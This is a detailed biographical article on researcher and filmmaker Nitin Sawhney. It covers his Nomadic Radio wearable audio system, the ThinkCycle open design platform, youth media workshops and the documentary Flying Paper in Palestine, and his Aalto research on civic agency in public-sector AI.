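# Nitin Sawhney, researcher and filmmaker: career, methods and views on AI

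## Research at MIT: wearable audio and open design

Nitin Sawhney (born 1971) is a documentary filmmaker and a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. He is not the British musician of the same name. He trained as an engineer in the United States, took two degrees at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and later taught in New York and Finland, where his research turned to AI in public services. In order, his degrees and posts are:

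- 1993 and 1996: a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and a master's in information design and technology, both from Georgia Tech.
- 1998 and 2003: a second master's degree and a doctorate, both from the MIT Media Lab.
- After the doctorate: clinical-trial software, at Akaza Research and then at Cytel.
- The New School, New York: teaching and documentary film, in a career that also includes Voices Beyond Walls, a media programme for young Palestinians.
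- Aalto University, Finland: professor of practice, a post that recognises professional experience as well as academic research, and leader of a research group on AI and crises. He has since left Aalto.
- December 2025: docent at the University of the Arts Helsinki, a title that carries no salary of its own.

At Georgia Tech, Sawhney worked with David Balcom and Ian Smith on HyperCafe (1996), an early experiment in hypervideo, which is video with links that a viewer can follow as on a web page. The viewer entered a filmed café and chose which of several conversations to listen to. Some links were available for only a few seconds while a scene played, so the story depended on both what the viewer chose and when.

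Sawhney's master's thesis at MIT, *Contextual Awareness, Messaging and Communication in Nomadic Audio Environments* (1998), described a wearable audio system. Chris Schmandt, who worked on speech interfaces, supervised it. Sawhney's doctoral thesis, *Cooperative innovation in the commons* (2003), dealt with collaborative design over the web and was supervised by Alex Pentland. Pentland had also been a reader on the master's thesis, which may be why the wearable work is sometimes attributed to the doctorate.

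### Nomadic Radio

Nomadic Radio, the system in Sawhney's master's thesis, played people their messages through the day and was designed to avoid interrupting them at bad moments. Sawhney and Schmandt (1999) based part of their case in *Nomadic Radio* on an observational study of mobile professionals by Brid O'Conaill and David Frohlich. Other people interrupted these professionals more than four times an hour, for about two minutes each time. The person interrupted got some benefit in 64% of cases, but in 41% did not return to the earlier task. Holding all calls would have prevented a lot of useful contact. Pagers and phones of the period offered little middle ground, since most made the same noise for trivial and urgent messages.

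The wearer of Nomadic Radio carried a small Toshiba Libretto computer and a neckpiece, a research prototype from the telecoms company Nortel, with two directional speakers on the shoulders and a directional microphone on the chest. Email, voicemail, hourly news and calendar reminders came in over a wireless network, and the wearer could browse them by voice or with buttons. The main question was how the system should handle messages that arrived while the wearer was busy. It gave each message a score between 0 and 1, and the score determined which of seven notification levels the wearer heard.

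| Level | What the wearer hears | Score to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silence | Nothing | 0 |
| 2. Ambient sound | Flowing water in the background | 0.263 |
| 3. Auditory cue | A short sound, or a snatch of the sender's voice | 0.416 |
| 4. Summary | Sender and subject, spoken | 0.525 |
| 5. Preview | First 100 characters of a text, or a fifth of a recording | 0.610 |
| 6. Full message | The whole message, in the background | 0.679 |
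| 7. Foreground | The whole message, louder and apparently closer | 0.737 |

The water sound ran whenever the system was awake, and its pitch rose while a message was downloading. A short email sounded like a splash and a two-minute news bulletin like a faster stream, so the wearer had a rough idea of a message's length before hearing it. At the third level, the system could play a "VoiceCue", one or two seconds of the sender's voice cut from an old voicemail. At the top level, software moved the apparent source of a recording quickly towards the listener, held it there for four-fifths of the recording and then let it drift back.

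Three inputs went into the score. The first was the priority of the message. A filtering program called CLUES compared each email with the user's calendar, address book, to-do list and record of outgoing messages and calls, and the user could add fixed rules for particular people or subjects. The result was a rank *i* from 1 to 8, which the system converted to a number between 0 and 1:

Priority(*i*) = log(*i*) / log(maximum level), where the maximum level is 8

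Rank 1 scores 0, rank 2 scores 0.33, rank 4 scores 0.67 and rank 8 scores 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, the gaps between scores shrink as the rank number rises, and ranks 7 and 8 differ by only 0.06.

Recent use was the second input. Someone who had just given a command was probably willing to hear more, so the value was high straight after an action and reached zero after 15 minutes, when the system went to sleep:

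Usage = (log(900) − log(seconds since last action)) / log(900)

Sawhney wanted usage to vary little just after an action and more as the 15-minute limit approached, but the formula does the reverse. The value drops from 0.66 to 0.40 between 10 and 60 seconds of idleness, but only from 0.06 to 0 between 10 and 15 minutes. In practice, it fell much faster after an action than he intended.

The third input was the likelihood of conversation. Software listened through the microphone and estimated how probable it was that people nearby were talking, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weighted average then combined the three values, with the conversation value turned upside down so that more talk meant a quieter notification:

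Notification level = (Priority × *w*₁ + Usage × *w*₂ + (1 − Speech) × *w*₃) / 3

The user could set the weights to high, medium or low interruption, or adjust them on a graph. The same score also set a pause between the first cue and the message itself:

Delay = (1 − Notification level) × 20 seconds

The pause before a message played gave the wearer time to cancel it. By default, the pause lasted at most twenty seconds, but the wearer could change this limit.

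One email from the thesis's logs illustrates the whole calculation. It arrived on 27 April 1998, marked "timely", 21 seconds after the user's last action, with no speech detected. The log includes the idle time, the speech value and the results, but not the priority rank or the starting weights. The rank of 6 and the weights of 0.76, 0.95 and 0.95 used here are inferred from the logged numbers and reproduce them exactly.

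- Priority: log(6) / log(8) = 0.862, and 0.862 × 0.76 = 0.655.
- Usage: (log(900) − log(21)) / log(900) = 0.552, and 0.552 × 0.95 = 0.525.
- Conversation: (1 − 0) × 0.95 = 0.950.
- Notification level: (0.655 + 0.525 + 0.950) / 3 = 0.710.
- Delay: (1 − 0.710) × 20 = 5.8 seconds.

The message scored 0.710, between the thresholds of 0.679 and 0.737, so it qualified for level 6 and the system scheduled it to play in full. Sawhney calls it a summary in his caption, but the log lists "full body" and the thresholds support the log. The user pressed a button and stopped the message before it began.

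Each time the wearer pressed the button to cancel a message, the system also cut all three weights by 5%. It raised them if the wearer asked to hear a message within 60 seconds and left them unchanged if the wearer ignored it. After one such cut, an identical email in identical conditions would score 0.674 and get only a preview. The adjustment applied to every later message, not just ones like the cancelled message, so someone who silenced a dull group email would also hear a little less of an urgent one. Sawhney and Schmandt described this as local adaptation and left learning a long-term policy to future work.

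Conversation could make a much bigger difference. With the speech value at 1 instead of 0, the same email would score 0.393 and produce only the sound of water. If someone was deep in conversation and had not touched the device for 15 minutes, even a message of the highest priority would score only 0.253 at these weights, and the device would stay silent. Sawhney wanted important messages to get through to inactive users, and this one would have done so in a quiet room.

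The thesis did not test any of this around other people. Its trial data covered 26 messages over three days, and the speech value was zero for every one. The plots show that scores rose with priority and recent use, as the formula requires, but not whether the wearer would have agreed with the scores.

Sawhney and Schmandt tested their wearable audio system in a small user trial. In 1999 they reported on one novice who wore it for two days. *Nomadic Radio* (Sawhney and Schmandt, 2000) gives a fuller account, in which two novices used the system instead of their pagers for two to three hours over three days. One of them is probably the person from the earlier report, since the remarks match closely. By then the speech detector recognised the sounds it had been trained on with over 90% accuracy.

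Both users could follow notifications while reading or typing, but both sometimes lost concentration when a message was spoken while they were listening to someone else. They liked the water sound best. It took almost no effort to attend to, and they wanted it on all the time as reassurance that the machine was still working. They also found VoiceCues useful. The sounds that signalled priority were the least useful, even though the system was built around ranking messages, but the users did care that a message came in a suitable form.

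Users had more trouble with the device around other people. One hardly spoke to it because commands took too long and intruded on meetings. An office-mate overheard a message that had made one of the two users laugh. Both users turned the volume down for privacy, then had to turn it up again when the room got noisy. One switched off all audio for an important meeting with his academic adviser, although the model was supposed to handle such occasions automatically.

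The trial had only two users and no comparison group. The researchers could not watch the users all the time and relied on interviews for much of what they learned. Both users thought Nomadic Radio was worth using instead of a pager, but Sawhney and Schmandt called for a long trial with more people. The trial is better evidence of what annoyed the users than of whether the formula picked the right moments.

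### ThinkCycle

For his doctorate, Sawhney shifted his focus from individual attention to group work. In 2000 he and five other Media Lab doctoral students, among them Saul Griffith and Ravi Pappu, started ThinkCycle, a website where engineers, doctors and aid organisations could work together on products for poor communities. In *Sharing Distributed Design Knowledge for Open Collaborative Design*, Sawhney, Griffith and colleagues gave examples such as water filters, simpler intravenous drips for cholera patients in refugee camps, and cheap prescription glasses. They argued that markets, universities and governments had mostly neglected such products, and that teams that did produce a good design rarely recorded how they had developed it.

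Sawhney modelled open design on open-source software, whose developers publish the code so that anyone can inspect and improve it. He also drew on the Appropriate Technology movement of the 1970s, which favoured small, local and affordable devices and considered it unethical to restrict access to socially valuable ideas. His thesis called for participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. One of its opening questions was how a farmer in Botswana might develop a solution for his own community with the help of outside researchers.

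Each ThinkCycle project began with a problem that a member posted or that the organisers requested from a non-governmental organisation. Specialists in the field reviewed the problem before designers took it up, and returned to comment on the designs as they developed. Each problem had its own area on the site, with a discussion space, team pages, a library of publications and an archive. Anybody could register and post a sketch or a criticism, and a section called Soapbox was for rants. This account comes from a case study by Jill Coffin, reproduced in the P2P Foundation's wiki entry *ThinkCycle*.

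The *Wired* report followed a team under Timothy Prestero, an engineer who wanted a better drip for cholera. The disease kills by dehydration, so patients need fluid fast. A computer-regulated drip could cost $2,000. Other kinds cost as little as 35 cents, but untrained helpers found them too complicated. Prestero's students knew engineering but lacked medical expertise, so physicians on ThinkCycle checked their designs and suggested new directions. Within months the team had a flow control that cost about $1.25 to manufacture, based on the rotameter, a gauge from chemical engineering. When *Wired* published the story, Prestero was still negotiating with a manufacturer, so the successful design had not yet led to successful treatment.

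By 2003 the site had more than 2,000 users. To find out how they worked, Sawhney studied MIT design courses from 2001 and 2002 in which student teams took on problems of this kind. He concluded that cooperative design is best understood as a social process, and that review by people elsewhere helps sustain it online. He also found that the tools needed to be lighter and to fit in with email.

In a January 2003 lecture, Sawhney reported that 81% of users called ThinkCycle useful, but that some groups gave up posting and just emailed each other because documenting everything took too long, according to a listener's notes (*Talks, Spring 2003*, 2003). Coffin, citing the thesis, added that many teams worked face to face in the same building at MIT, then wrote up their work on the site out of obligation and regarded this as a waste of time. Both findings can be true, since a library of other people's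 designs may be useful to someone who resents having to add to it. But the 81% is reported without the number of people asked, and it measures users' opinions rather than whether the site led to better designs.

Ownership of the designs was the harder problem. Most projects in the courses began in the open, but according to the lecture notes, not all of them stayed open. The teams behind a hand-powered generator, a sand-based water filter and a portable reading device kept their designs public. Three other teams filed patents, and a team working on an incubator for premature babies kept its design secret.

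The reasons for patenting or withholding designs varied, and few were commercial. The cholera team feared that somebody else would patent the idea and restrict it, and wanted control over manufacturing because a badly made device could kill. The incubator team also worried about bad copies, and wanted to validate the design before releasing it. A student who was left as the only developer of a cane for blind people patented it because a patent would look good on a résumé. The team making low-cost glasses had a commercial motive for both patenting and keeping quiet.

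Sara Boettiger later described the same pattern among the website's pilot teams, more than half of which avoided disclosing their designs on its public pages and carried on in private online rooms. The blog post *ThinkCycle* (2009) quotes the passage. In *Issues in IP management to support open access in collaborative innovation models*, Boettiger (2007) also argued that inventors who put a technology in the public domain lose the leverage a patent would give them over what others do with it, and that competitors may surround it with patents of their own. This makes the cholera team's choice look reasonable, because publishing everything about a physical product can end in less access to it. ThinkCycle's analogy with open source was weakest here, since copyright on software works differently.

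Sawhney left open the question of who should own a design that many people have made together. A student exercise may start out too slight to patent and belong, in effect, to everyone who commented on it. If it becomes a marketable product, those contributors have a reason to dispute who owns it, and the thesis describes "much ambiguity and conflict" at that point. The thesis classifies the forms of protection the teams chose and the conditions in which they chose them, without prescribing one. In the lecture, he argued that no fixed policy would suit every project and that universities should support alternatives to patenting. He also proposed a worldwide registry for small inventions that fall short of a patent. The dated record of contributions on a site like ThinkCycle could help show who had suggested what, but not how much each suggestion was worth.

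It is also doubtful how far the site reached the people it was meant for. When someone at the lecture asked how much the work touched real people, Sawhney was not sure, and pointed to the project's yearly conference, which tried to recruit grassroots inventors. The evidence about how ThinkCycle worked comes largely from MIT students rather than from people like the farmer in Botswana. Once the founders began to leave the university, nobody had enough authority or time to keep discussions on track, and Coffin noted that posts lost focus. By 2009, the blog post's writer considered the site moribund.

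### Clinical-trial software

Open source had a firmer commercial basis at Akaza Research, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that made software for clinical trials. Outlines of Sawhney's career name him as a co-founder, but the company's *Company Profile* does not mention him. It lists Cal Collins as chief executive, along with Ben Baumann and Bob Palladino. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the work was Sawhney's.

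Akaza's product, OpenClinica, collected and managed the data that researchers record at patient visits. Anyone could use the core program for free, and Akaza sold support, training, hosting and an enterprise version to organisations. It therefore had paid staff with a reason to maintain the shared code, which ThinkCycle had lacked. The company was incorporated in 2006 as a spin-off from Isovera. It reported 20 commercial customers, a community of more than 3,000 users and revenue that tripled in 2007. Sawhney later worked at Cytel, which makes statistical software for designing and analysing clinical trials.

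## Participatory media, documentary film and The New School

Sawhney had been preoccupied with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict since 2000, when heavy violence broke out during his doctorate and he began organising film screenings and discussions about it at MIT. By 2006 he felt that thinking about it was no longer enough, according to *Giving Voices to Those Behind Walls*, a profile in the alumni publication Slice of MIT. That summer he took unpaid leave from his software firm and went to the West Bank with a laptop and video cameras in a backpack. He worked with community centres in the refugee camps to set up Voices Beyond Walls, a programme that taught Palestinian children to make short films.

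This was participatory media, meaning film, audio or other media that a community's members make themselves, usually after training, instead of outsiders making it about them. *Participatory Media Among Palestinian Youth* (Komer, 2012) explains that Julie Norman, a researcher who studied such projects in the West Bank and later worked with Sawhney, thought they often challenged the mainstream media's account of a place.

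### Voices Beyond Walls

The first pilot workshops took place in the Balata and Jenin camps. A standard workshop lasted seven to ten days and took 20 to 25 young people aged 10 to 16. Local and international volunteers worked with them in small groups to make short videos from stories, drama, poetry, photography and music. According to the Providence Palestinian Film Festival's *Voices Beyond Walls Project*, about a dozen workshops in six camps produced nearly 60 shorts. The volunteers relied on organisations already working in the camps. These included the Freedom Theater in Jenin and the Lajee Center in Aida, according to YDME, a website about youth media programmes.

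The best-documented workshops took place in 2010, when the programme reached Gaza. They were longer than usual, and Sawhney began by training adults who could run workshops themselves. He expected 20 to 25 people at a three-day course in Gaza City, but about 36 came, most of whom already worked with young people. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Participatory Youth Media Training Conducted in Gaza* describes the course day by day. Frequent power cuts often stopped the projector. On the first day, small groups explored an issue in a neighbourhood with cameras, hand-drawn maps and brief interviews, and one group produced a tour of the best pastry shops. On the second day, they worked on drama exercises and storyboards. On the third, a human rights trainer covered the law on children's rights, and the groups shot and edited one-minute films. The trainers also planned to give the children press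 passes with a list of their rights on the back.

Forty children then took part in two parallel workshops of three weeks each, one in the al-Aroub camp in the West Bank and the other in the Jabaliya camp in Gaza. The Electronic Intifada's *Youth re-imagine life through short films* sets out the order of work:

1. The children learned digital photography and practised it for two days by mapping their own neighbourhood.
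2. In teams of four or five, they developed a story, a storyboard and a script.
3. They rehearsed through drama exercises, which made many of the teenagers shy, especially in mixed groups.
4. They filmed on location.
5. They edited the footage, often the most arduous stage.

The result was nine films. In a comedy from al-Aroub, two children with branches on their heads play soldiers who argue in gibberish and close the camp gate, so a student cannot get to school. The local audience laughed heartily. In a film from Gaza, a girl trying to escape the noise of the camp's diesel generators meets a deaf person. Around 200 people came to each premiere.

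The workshops' effect on the children is much harder to judge. In *Voices beyond walls*, Sawhney (2009) drew on three years of workshops to consider how digital storytelling could empower young people in refugee camps. In the abstract of this four-page paper, he offers "key lessons learned" and ideas for tools that programmes elsewhere could use, but mentions no comparison group or measured effect. Judging by the abstract, the paper is a practitioner's account of his own programme, useful to someone planning a similar one but weak evidence that the children gained anything lasting.

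The 2010 workshops had a more deliberate evaluation. Voices Beyond Walls' *Re-imagining Gaza* (2010) lists focus groups, questionnaires and video interviews that the children conducted with each other. One boy said in an interview that he had found the editing software difficult at first but now felt "like a professional". Remarks like this show that the children enjoyed the work and learned to use the equipment, though children tend to say such things at the end of a course, when their trainers are nearby and a diploma ceremony is coming up.

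Sawhney planned to follow the Gaza participants and their families for a year to see whether children who regularly made their own media coped better than others in the same camp. It is unclear whether he completed the study. The design had a weakness, since children who sign up for a film course may already be more confident than those who don't. A fairer comparison would be with children who applied but did not get in. In al-Aroub there were about thirty of them, because fifty had signed up for twenty places.

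A researcher, probably Norman, warned in a paper for the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) that people from outside a community can struggle to preserve the independence they want young people to have. The warning was based on fieldwork in the West Bank between 2006 and 2008, when Voices Beyond Walls was starting. Training local adults in 2010 partly addressed this concern, because they could continue the programme without Sawhney.

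### Media Barrios and the Boston festival

In "Envisioning Jerusalem through Media Barrios and Performance Spaces", Sawhney, Norman and Raed Yacoub, of the Youth Media Initiative in Ramallah, proposed giving this kind of work a permanent place in the city. Neighbourhood centres for media and the arts would connect poor communities and help renew the areas around them. The three suggested two pilot sites, Kafr Aqab and the Shuafat refugee camp.

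They entered it in Just Jerusalem, an MIT competition for ideas on how the city's people might live together in peace by mid-century. MIT News' *'Just Jerusalem' competition winners announced* reports more than 125 eligible proposals, which a jury judged without seeing the entrants' names. In 2008 the jury chose four top winners, including Media Barrios, and seven honourable mentions. The top prize was a fellowship at MIT to work out how to put the idea into practice, so the award recognised a plan rather than a working centre. Sawhney was still developing the project as a fellow of MIT's Jerusalem 2050 programme, and it is unclear whether a centre ever opened at either site.

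In *Youth, self, other*, Asthana (2015) discusses a 2009 article in which Sawhney and others considered children's arts programmes as a means of urban renewal in Jerusalem. Asthana found this and similar studies perceptive but thought most of them assumed too much about growing up, as if every child moved through the same stages towards adulthood. In a refugee camp, a father's arrest or a night raid can change a child's life without warning. The criticism matters for a programme like Sawhney's because such events can intervene, so a film course may not lead a child to a media career or civic life.

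The fellowship also brought Sawhney back to MIT as a lecturer in the visual arts programme, later called Art, Culture and Technology. In autumn 2010 he was due to teach Networked Cultures and Participatory Media, a course that drew on the workshops. He had also co-founded the Boston Palestine Film Festival, which he helped to organise every year from 2007, according to MIT Program in Art, Culture and Technology's *Nitin Sawhney*. The festival brought Palestinian cinema to American audiences. Sawhney told Slice of MIT that helping Americans understand why the conflict continued had proved the bigger challenge.

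### Flying Paper

*Flying Paper*, Sawhney's first feature-length documentary, grew out of the Jabaliya workshop. He and Roger Hill, an American filmmaker who worked there as a trainer, wanted to reach a wider audience than the short films could. They had heard that the United Nations was organising an attempt on the world record for the most kites in the air at once. At the end of the workshop, Sawhney invited the best trainees to join the film's crew. The workshop was due to finish on 25 July 2010, and the record attempt took place on 29 July.

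About a dozen children joined. Shihabi (2013), in *Flying Paper*, describes six production units, each with its own cameras, which handled writing, locations, interviews, photography and part of the filming. The reasons for this were practical as well as principled. Getting a whole film crew in and out of Gaza was difficult, and the children could keep filming after the directors had left and send them the footage. Abeer, a teenager from Jabaliya who wanted to be a journalist, did the most. She conducted interviews, narrated and appeared in the film, and became a co-producer.

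The other main character is Musa, a 13-year-old kite maker from Seifa, a village near Gaza's northern border. He makes kites from sticks, newspaper and wheat paste, a craft his grandfather passed on, and tries to build one strong enough to carry a camera. On the day of the record attempt, children flew 7,202 kites and broke the record of 3,710 that Gaza had set a year earlier. The children also talk among themselves about the war of 2008–09. In one scene, several girls on a bed discuss a missile attack and insist they were not frightened, until one admits she just wanted her mother. Animated sequences show a kite drifting past fighter planes and barbed wire. The British musician who shares Sawhney's name contributed original music.

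When the filmmakers return a year later, Musa no longer talks about kites. He describes hiding under trees during a missile attack and says he would like to get out and see the world. Heavy bombing hit both Seifa and Jabaliya in November 2012, when the film was nearly finished. Anne Paq, a co-producer, was there filming, but the directors left out the new footage so as not to change the story.

In an interview for Tales of a City by the Sea's *New Gaza Documentary Flying Paper captures children's creative resilience* (2013), Sawhney described the film as told purely through children's voices. The voices on screen are the children's, but they had less say in what the film would be. Sawhney and Hill chose the subject, professional editors cut the footage, and the directors decided what to leave out. The workshop shorts, which the children wrote and edited themselves, fit the definition of participatory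 media better than *Flying Paper*.

National Geographic's All Roads programme provided a seed grant, 286 people gave $28,956 through the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and small grants and donations covered more of the cost.

The film came out in 2013, though some sources give 2014. The directors finished it at the end of 2012 and showed it in Seifa in February 2013. Its first festival was the Athens International Film and Video Festival in Ohio that April. The New School screened it on 27 June 2013 at a conference on children and interaction design that Sawhney co-chaired, and HuffPost covered the event in *The First New York Screening of the Documentary Flying Paper*. The later date may come from The New School's *Kites, Hearts, Records Fly*, which announced the film's "New York debut" on Saturday 12 April. The year must be 2014, given the day of the week. Apple TV's page for *Flying Paper*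 also gives 2014.

Reviewers liked the children in the film but disagreed about the United Nations. Lunken (2013), in *Flying Paper (2013)*, saw a film about the practical good that international organisations can do. The reviewer in Contrary Magazine's *Flying Paper* found the UN staff mildly condescending and the event somewhat contrived, because the staff could leave Gaza afterwards and the children could not. The reviewer also thought the darker animations kept the film from looking like a promotion for the UN agency.

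Distributors were harder to win over. Uzma Hasan, the executive producer, said they kept calling it a soft story, which she took to mean that hopeful Palestinian children did not fit what people expected from Gaza. Sawhney also said nobody knew where to place a documentary that had child heroes and animation but was not a children's film. Both explanations appear in The Times of Israel's *Where kites, not katyushas, fill the sky*, and both come from people trying to sell the film. The Palestine Film Institute later showed a 52-minute version online, in January 2024.

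### Projects at The New School

Sawhney joined The New School, a university in New York, in 2011 as an assistant professor of media studies. There he set up the Engage Media Lab, which supported participatory media programmes and research with young people in Jerusalem and New York.

His work with adults began with Occupy, the protest movement against economic inequality that started in New York in September 2011. OccupyDataNYC held hackathons, short events where programmers, artists, researchers and protesters worked together on data about the movement. GIDEST's *Nitin Sawhney*, a profile from a research institute at The New School, names him as the leader of OccupyDataNYC in 2011 and 2012, although VJ Um Amel (2011), a media artist, organised the first OccupyData hackathon. The second took place in five cities over three days in March 2012. Participants made maps, charts and word clouds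 from collections of tweets and more than 5,000 responses to a survey about who took part in Occupy.

People who usually appeared in such data could therefore help choose the questions. In April 2013 the group held what it called a "hackathon on hackathons" to discuss whether this helped the movement. In their notice on the events website Meetup, the organisers asked whether hackathons could support political action at all and what other methods might work.

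In Guatemala, Sawhney turned from current protest to the memory of the country's armed conflict, which lasted from 1960 to 1996 and killed more than 200,000 people, most of them Mayan. He worked on the exhibition Guatemala Después ("Guatemala After") with the curators Anabella Acevedo and Pablo José Ramírez and with Ciudad de la Imaginación, a Guatemalan arts organisation. The New School (2015) describes 10 to 12 teams, made up of nearly 40 artists, social scientists and activists, who developed their projects through interviews and fieldwork in Guatemala from early 2014. One team revisited the war from the point of view of an indigenous village. Another interviewed people closely connected to the exhumation of disappeared relatives, and a third staged performances on city buses about violence against women. The exhibition opened in New York in April 2015, and a second showing was planned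 for Quetzaltenango, Guatemala, in June.

Sawhney also co-directed *Zona Intervenida*, a documentary about young artists who performed in a former railway station in Quetzaltenango. The army had used the site as a base, and soldiers committed atrocities there. The film follows the artists as they use dance, poetry, music and seeds to confront what happened, according to Independent Curators International, which hosted a preview. A worker at the cultural centre now on the site told the art magazine Contemporary And that written evidence about the site is scattered. Volunteers have been gathering testimony and searching military archives.

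In June 2018 Sawhney returned to evaluation, which had been the weak point of the Palestinian workshops. At a conference in Trondheim, Norway, he presented research on how teenagers can take part in assessment by recording spoken reflections, a method called audio journaling. The method resembles the interviews that children in Gaza had conducted with each other in 2010.

### Contestation in participatory design

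By then Sawhney was a faculty fellow at the Graduate Institute for Design, Ethnography and Social Thought (GIDEST), the source of the profile above. There he studied how contestation and agonism change participatory design, according to NYU Bernstein Conference's *Nitin Sawhney*. Contestation is open disagreement about a system or its purpose. Agonism, a political theory associated with the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, holds that conflict is a permanent part of democracy. Its supporters want opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies, but don't expect them to agree eventually.

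The fellowship led to "Ecologies of Contestation in Participatory Design" (2020), which Sawhney wrote with Anh Ton Tran. They argued that conflict can improve participatory design and that designers who smooth it over may lose something useful. A group can reach agreement because its weaker members gave way, and the finished design will not show their objections. If the disagreement stays in the open, the others at least have to answer it. Sawhney had seen disagreement avoided at ThinkCycle, where many teams dealt with worries about ownership by taking their designs off the public pages.

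Other designers have taken a similar view. In *Agonistic Arrangements*, Sivakumar argues that consensus-based environmental governance has trouble dealing with unequal power, and that design can help activists keep their differences with the state visible. Maffei, Rugeles Joya and colleagues (2026) present participatory design as a way to turn antagonism into agonism rather than remove conflict by technical means.

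Disagreement can improve things only if people are present and secure enough to argue. Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) ran two series of workshops with underserved communities in the United States and concluded in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* that the design workshop is "an affluent and privileged activity". If so, encouraging people to argue could favour those who are already used to being heard.

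Sawhney's own projects give this objection some force. The children in Jabaliya depended on him for cameras, training and a place on the film crew, so it would have been hard for them to tell him he had chosen the wrong story. Conflict may still be useful, but inviting disagreement is not enough. Participants also need some control over the project, such as a say in the budget or the final edit, if their objections are to change it.

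## Aalto University and FCAI: studying AI in public services

Sawhney's paper on contestation came out in 2020, the year he moved from New York to Helsinki to become professor of practice in Aalto University's Department of Computer Science. He and his partner arrived as countries were closing their borders over COVID-19. In *Engaging the social and political in designing technologies*, an Aalto University interview from his first months there, he said the university attracted him because science, engineering, art and design mixed easily. He also wanted to explore what the Nordic countries had done well, including participatory design. Teemu Leinonen, a friend on the staff whose doctoral thesis Sawhney had advised while at MIT, helped by inviting him to stay and introducing him to people.

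That summer he planned an online course on research and design in crises, including the pandemic. He also wanted to work on participatory design with children, voice interfaces and AI systems for emergency response. He did not list AI in public services, which became his main subject at Aalto. His research group, CRAI-CIS (Critical AI and Crisis Interrogatives), covered both AI and crises.

Sawhney had a modest role at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research network to which Aalto belongs. Aalto's profile of him lists membership of FCAI's programme on AI and Society as his only position there. FCAI publicised his main AI project, but others funded it.

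### Civic Agency in AI

That project grew out of another course, Critical AI and Data Justice in Society, in which Sawhney's students examined algorithms that public bodies were using. In summer 2021, the City of Helsinki and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society hosted a policy clinic that built on the students' case studies. The clinic aimed to work out how people could help oversee AI in Helsinki's vocational education, according to FCAI's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services*. The full project, Civic Agency in AI, started in January 2022.

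It dealt with public-sector AI, meaning algorithmic tools such as chatbots and recommendation systems that cities and state agencies use to deliver services. Possible case studies included digital counselling for migrants in Espoo and chatbots at Kela, Finland's social insurance institution. Civic agency is citizens' ability to understand, question and influence the systems that public bodies use on them.

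Sawhney illustrated the risk with the example of a library. An algorithm can recommend books based on what a reader has borrowed. But someone the reader has no reason to trust could look at the same records and mistake a person researching terrorism for a terrorist.

This can happen even if the software makes good recommendations from accurate records, because the harm comes from a second use of the data. The reader did not expect that use and cannot correct it without knowing about it. Limits on access and a way to find out and object might help, but a more accurate algorithm would not. The example is hypothetical, and Sawhney did not accuse any Finnish library of letting it happen. As cases of actual harm, he and his colleagues cited discriminatory algorithms that the Dutch tax authority used for childcare benefits and an Australian scheme that pursued vulnerable people for unlawful debts.

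The Kone Foundation, a Finnish funder of research and the arts, gave the project €326,500 for four years. Kone Foundation's *Citizen Agency in AI?* lists Sawhney as main applicant and two doctoral researchers, Karolina Drobotowicz and Kaisla Kajava, as monthly grant recipients. The Research Council of Finland added a grant for 2023–2027. Research.fi's *Civic Agency in AI?*, an entry in the national research register, lists €500,000 each for Sawhney and Petri Vuorimaa, a professor at Aalto.

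The two amounts are probably for one grant, since both are listed under the same decision number, 357349. The grant may have been entered twice because it was transferred to Vuorimaa, who now leads the study, when Sawhney left, although the register does not mention a transfer. If it is one grant, the project received €826,500 from the two funders, not €1.33 million.

### The language of AI policy

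Kajava led the project's work on language. In *Language of Algorithms*, Kajava and Sawhney (2023) examined 20 reports, totaling nearly 1,300 pages, by AI Watch, the European Commission's service for monitoring AI. They used grammar-parsing software to find sentences with "AI" as the subject, then looked at the verbs, which included "provide", "improve", "help", "create", "protect" and "threaten".

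One sentence in the reports credited AI with helping to counter the COVID-19 pandemic. Kajava and Sawhney objected that "AI" there stands for, and hides, the people who developed, funded or used it. The reports also described the adoption of AI as a race and AI itself as a force that transforms society. The study of this grammar became part of a project on civic agency because officials can only prepare for a force, but if they think instead of a series of decisions to buy and install software, citizens can ask who made those decisions and why.

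As a remedy, they proposed talking about the people who design, run and govern these systems. They cited a stricter proposal by another researcher, Rehak, to stop using the words "agency" and "autonomy" about AI altogether.

Kajava and Sawhney showed that this way of writing exists in the reports, but not how much it matters. They listed verbs without saying how often each occurred, and did not compare AI with other technologies. Readers may not take such wording literally, since people say that aspirin prevents heart attacks without thinking that it has intentions. To find out whether the wording misleads officials, someone would have to test it on readers. Kajava and Sawhney also called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, a faraway scenario, which now seems less convincing than their point about grammar.

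Their second set of texts consisted of about 300 responses to the AI Act, the EU law on AI that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. Companies and business associations sent the most, followed by non-governmental organisations and academic institutions. Kajava and Sawhney ranked the keywords in each group's responses. Businesses were mainly concerned with the definition of AI and the cost and duties of compliance, while academics wrote more about harm to individuals and groups, human rights and democracy.

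The definition mattered because it would determine who had to comply. In an earlier consultation, one organisation opposed any regulation of AI while the term was so poorly defined. Another accepted that recruitment software could discriminate, but thought a chatbot that answered questions about vacancies was hardly high-risk.

The analysis covered only responses in English, and keywords are a more reliable guide to topics than to positions. The number of responses also does not measure public opinion. Kajava and Sawhney noted that large, established organisations often have the best chance to take part in this way. People who depend on a benefits office are less likely to have paid staff to comment on a draft law for them.

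### Interviews and workshops

Drobotowicz, Truong and colleagues, including Sawhney, held in-depth interviews with ten practitioners who managed, developed or designed AI services for *Practitioners' Perspectives on Inclusion and Civic Empowerment in Finnish Public Sector AI* (2023). The practitioners worked at three large public organisations, in municipal services, taxation and social insurance.

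Discussion of inclusion and civic empowerment had barely begun in these organisations. The practitioners took inclusion to mean services that everyone in society could use. They understood civic empowerment in three ways:

- The institution is open about what it does.
- Citizens help shape the services.
- The services are easier to use.

Easier use is the least demanding of these meanings of empowerment, and it can leave citizens with no more influence than before. A benefit application that is filled in automatically may save the applicant an hour but give them no way to see why the agency refused it. It would count as empowerment in the practitioners' third sense, but it would not give citizens civic agency in Sawhney's sense.

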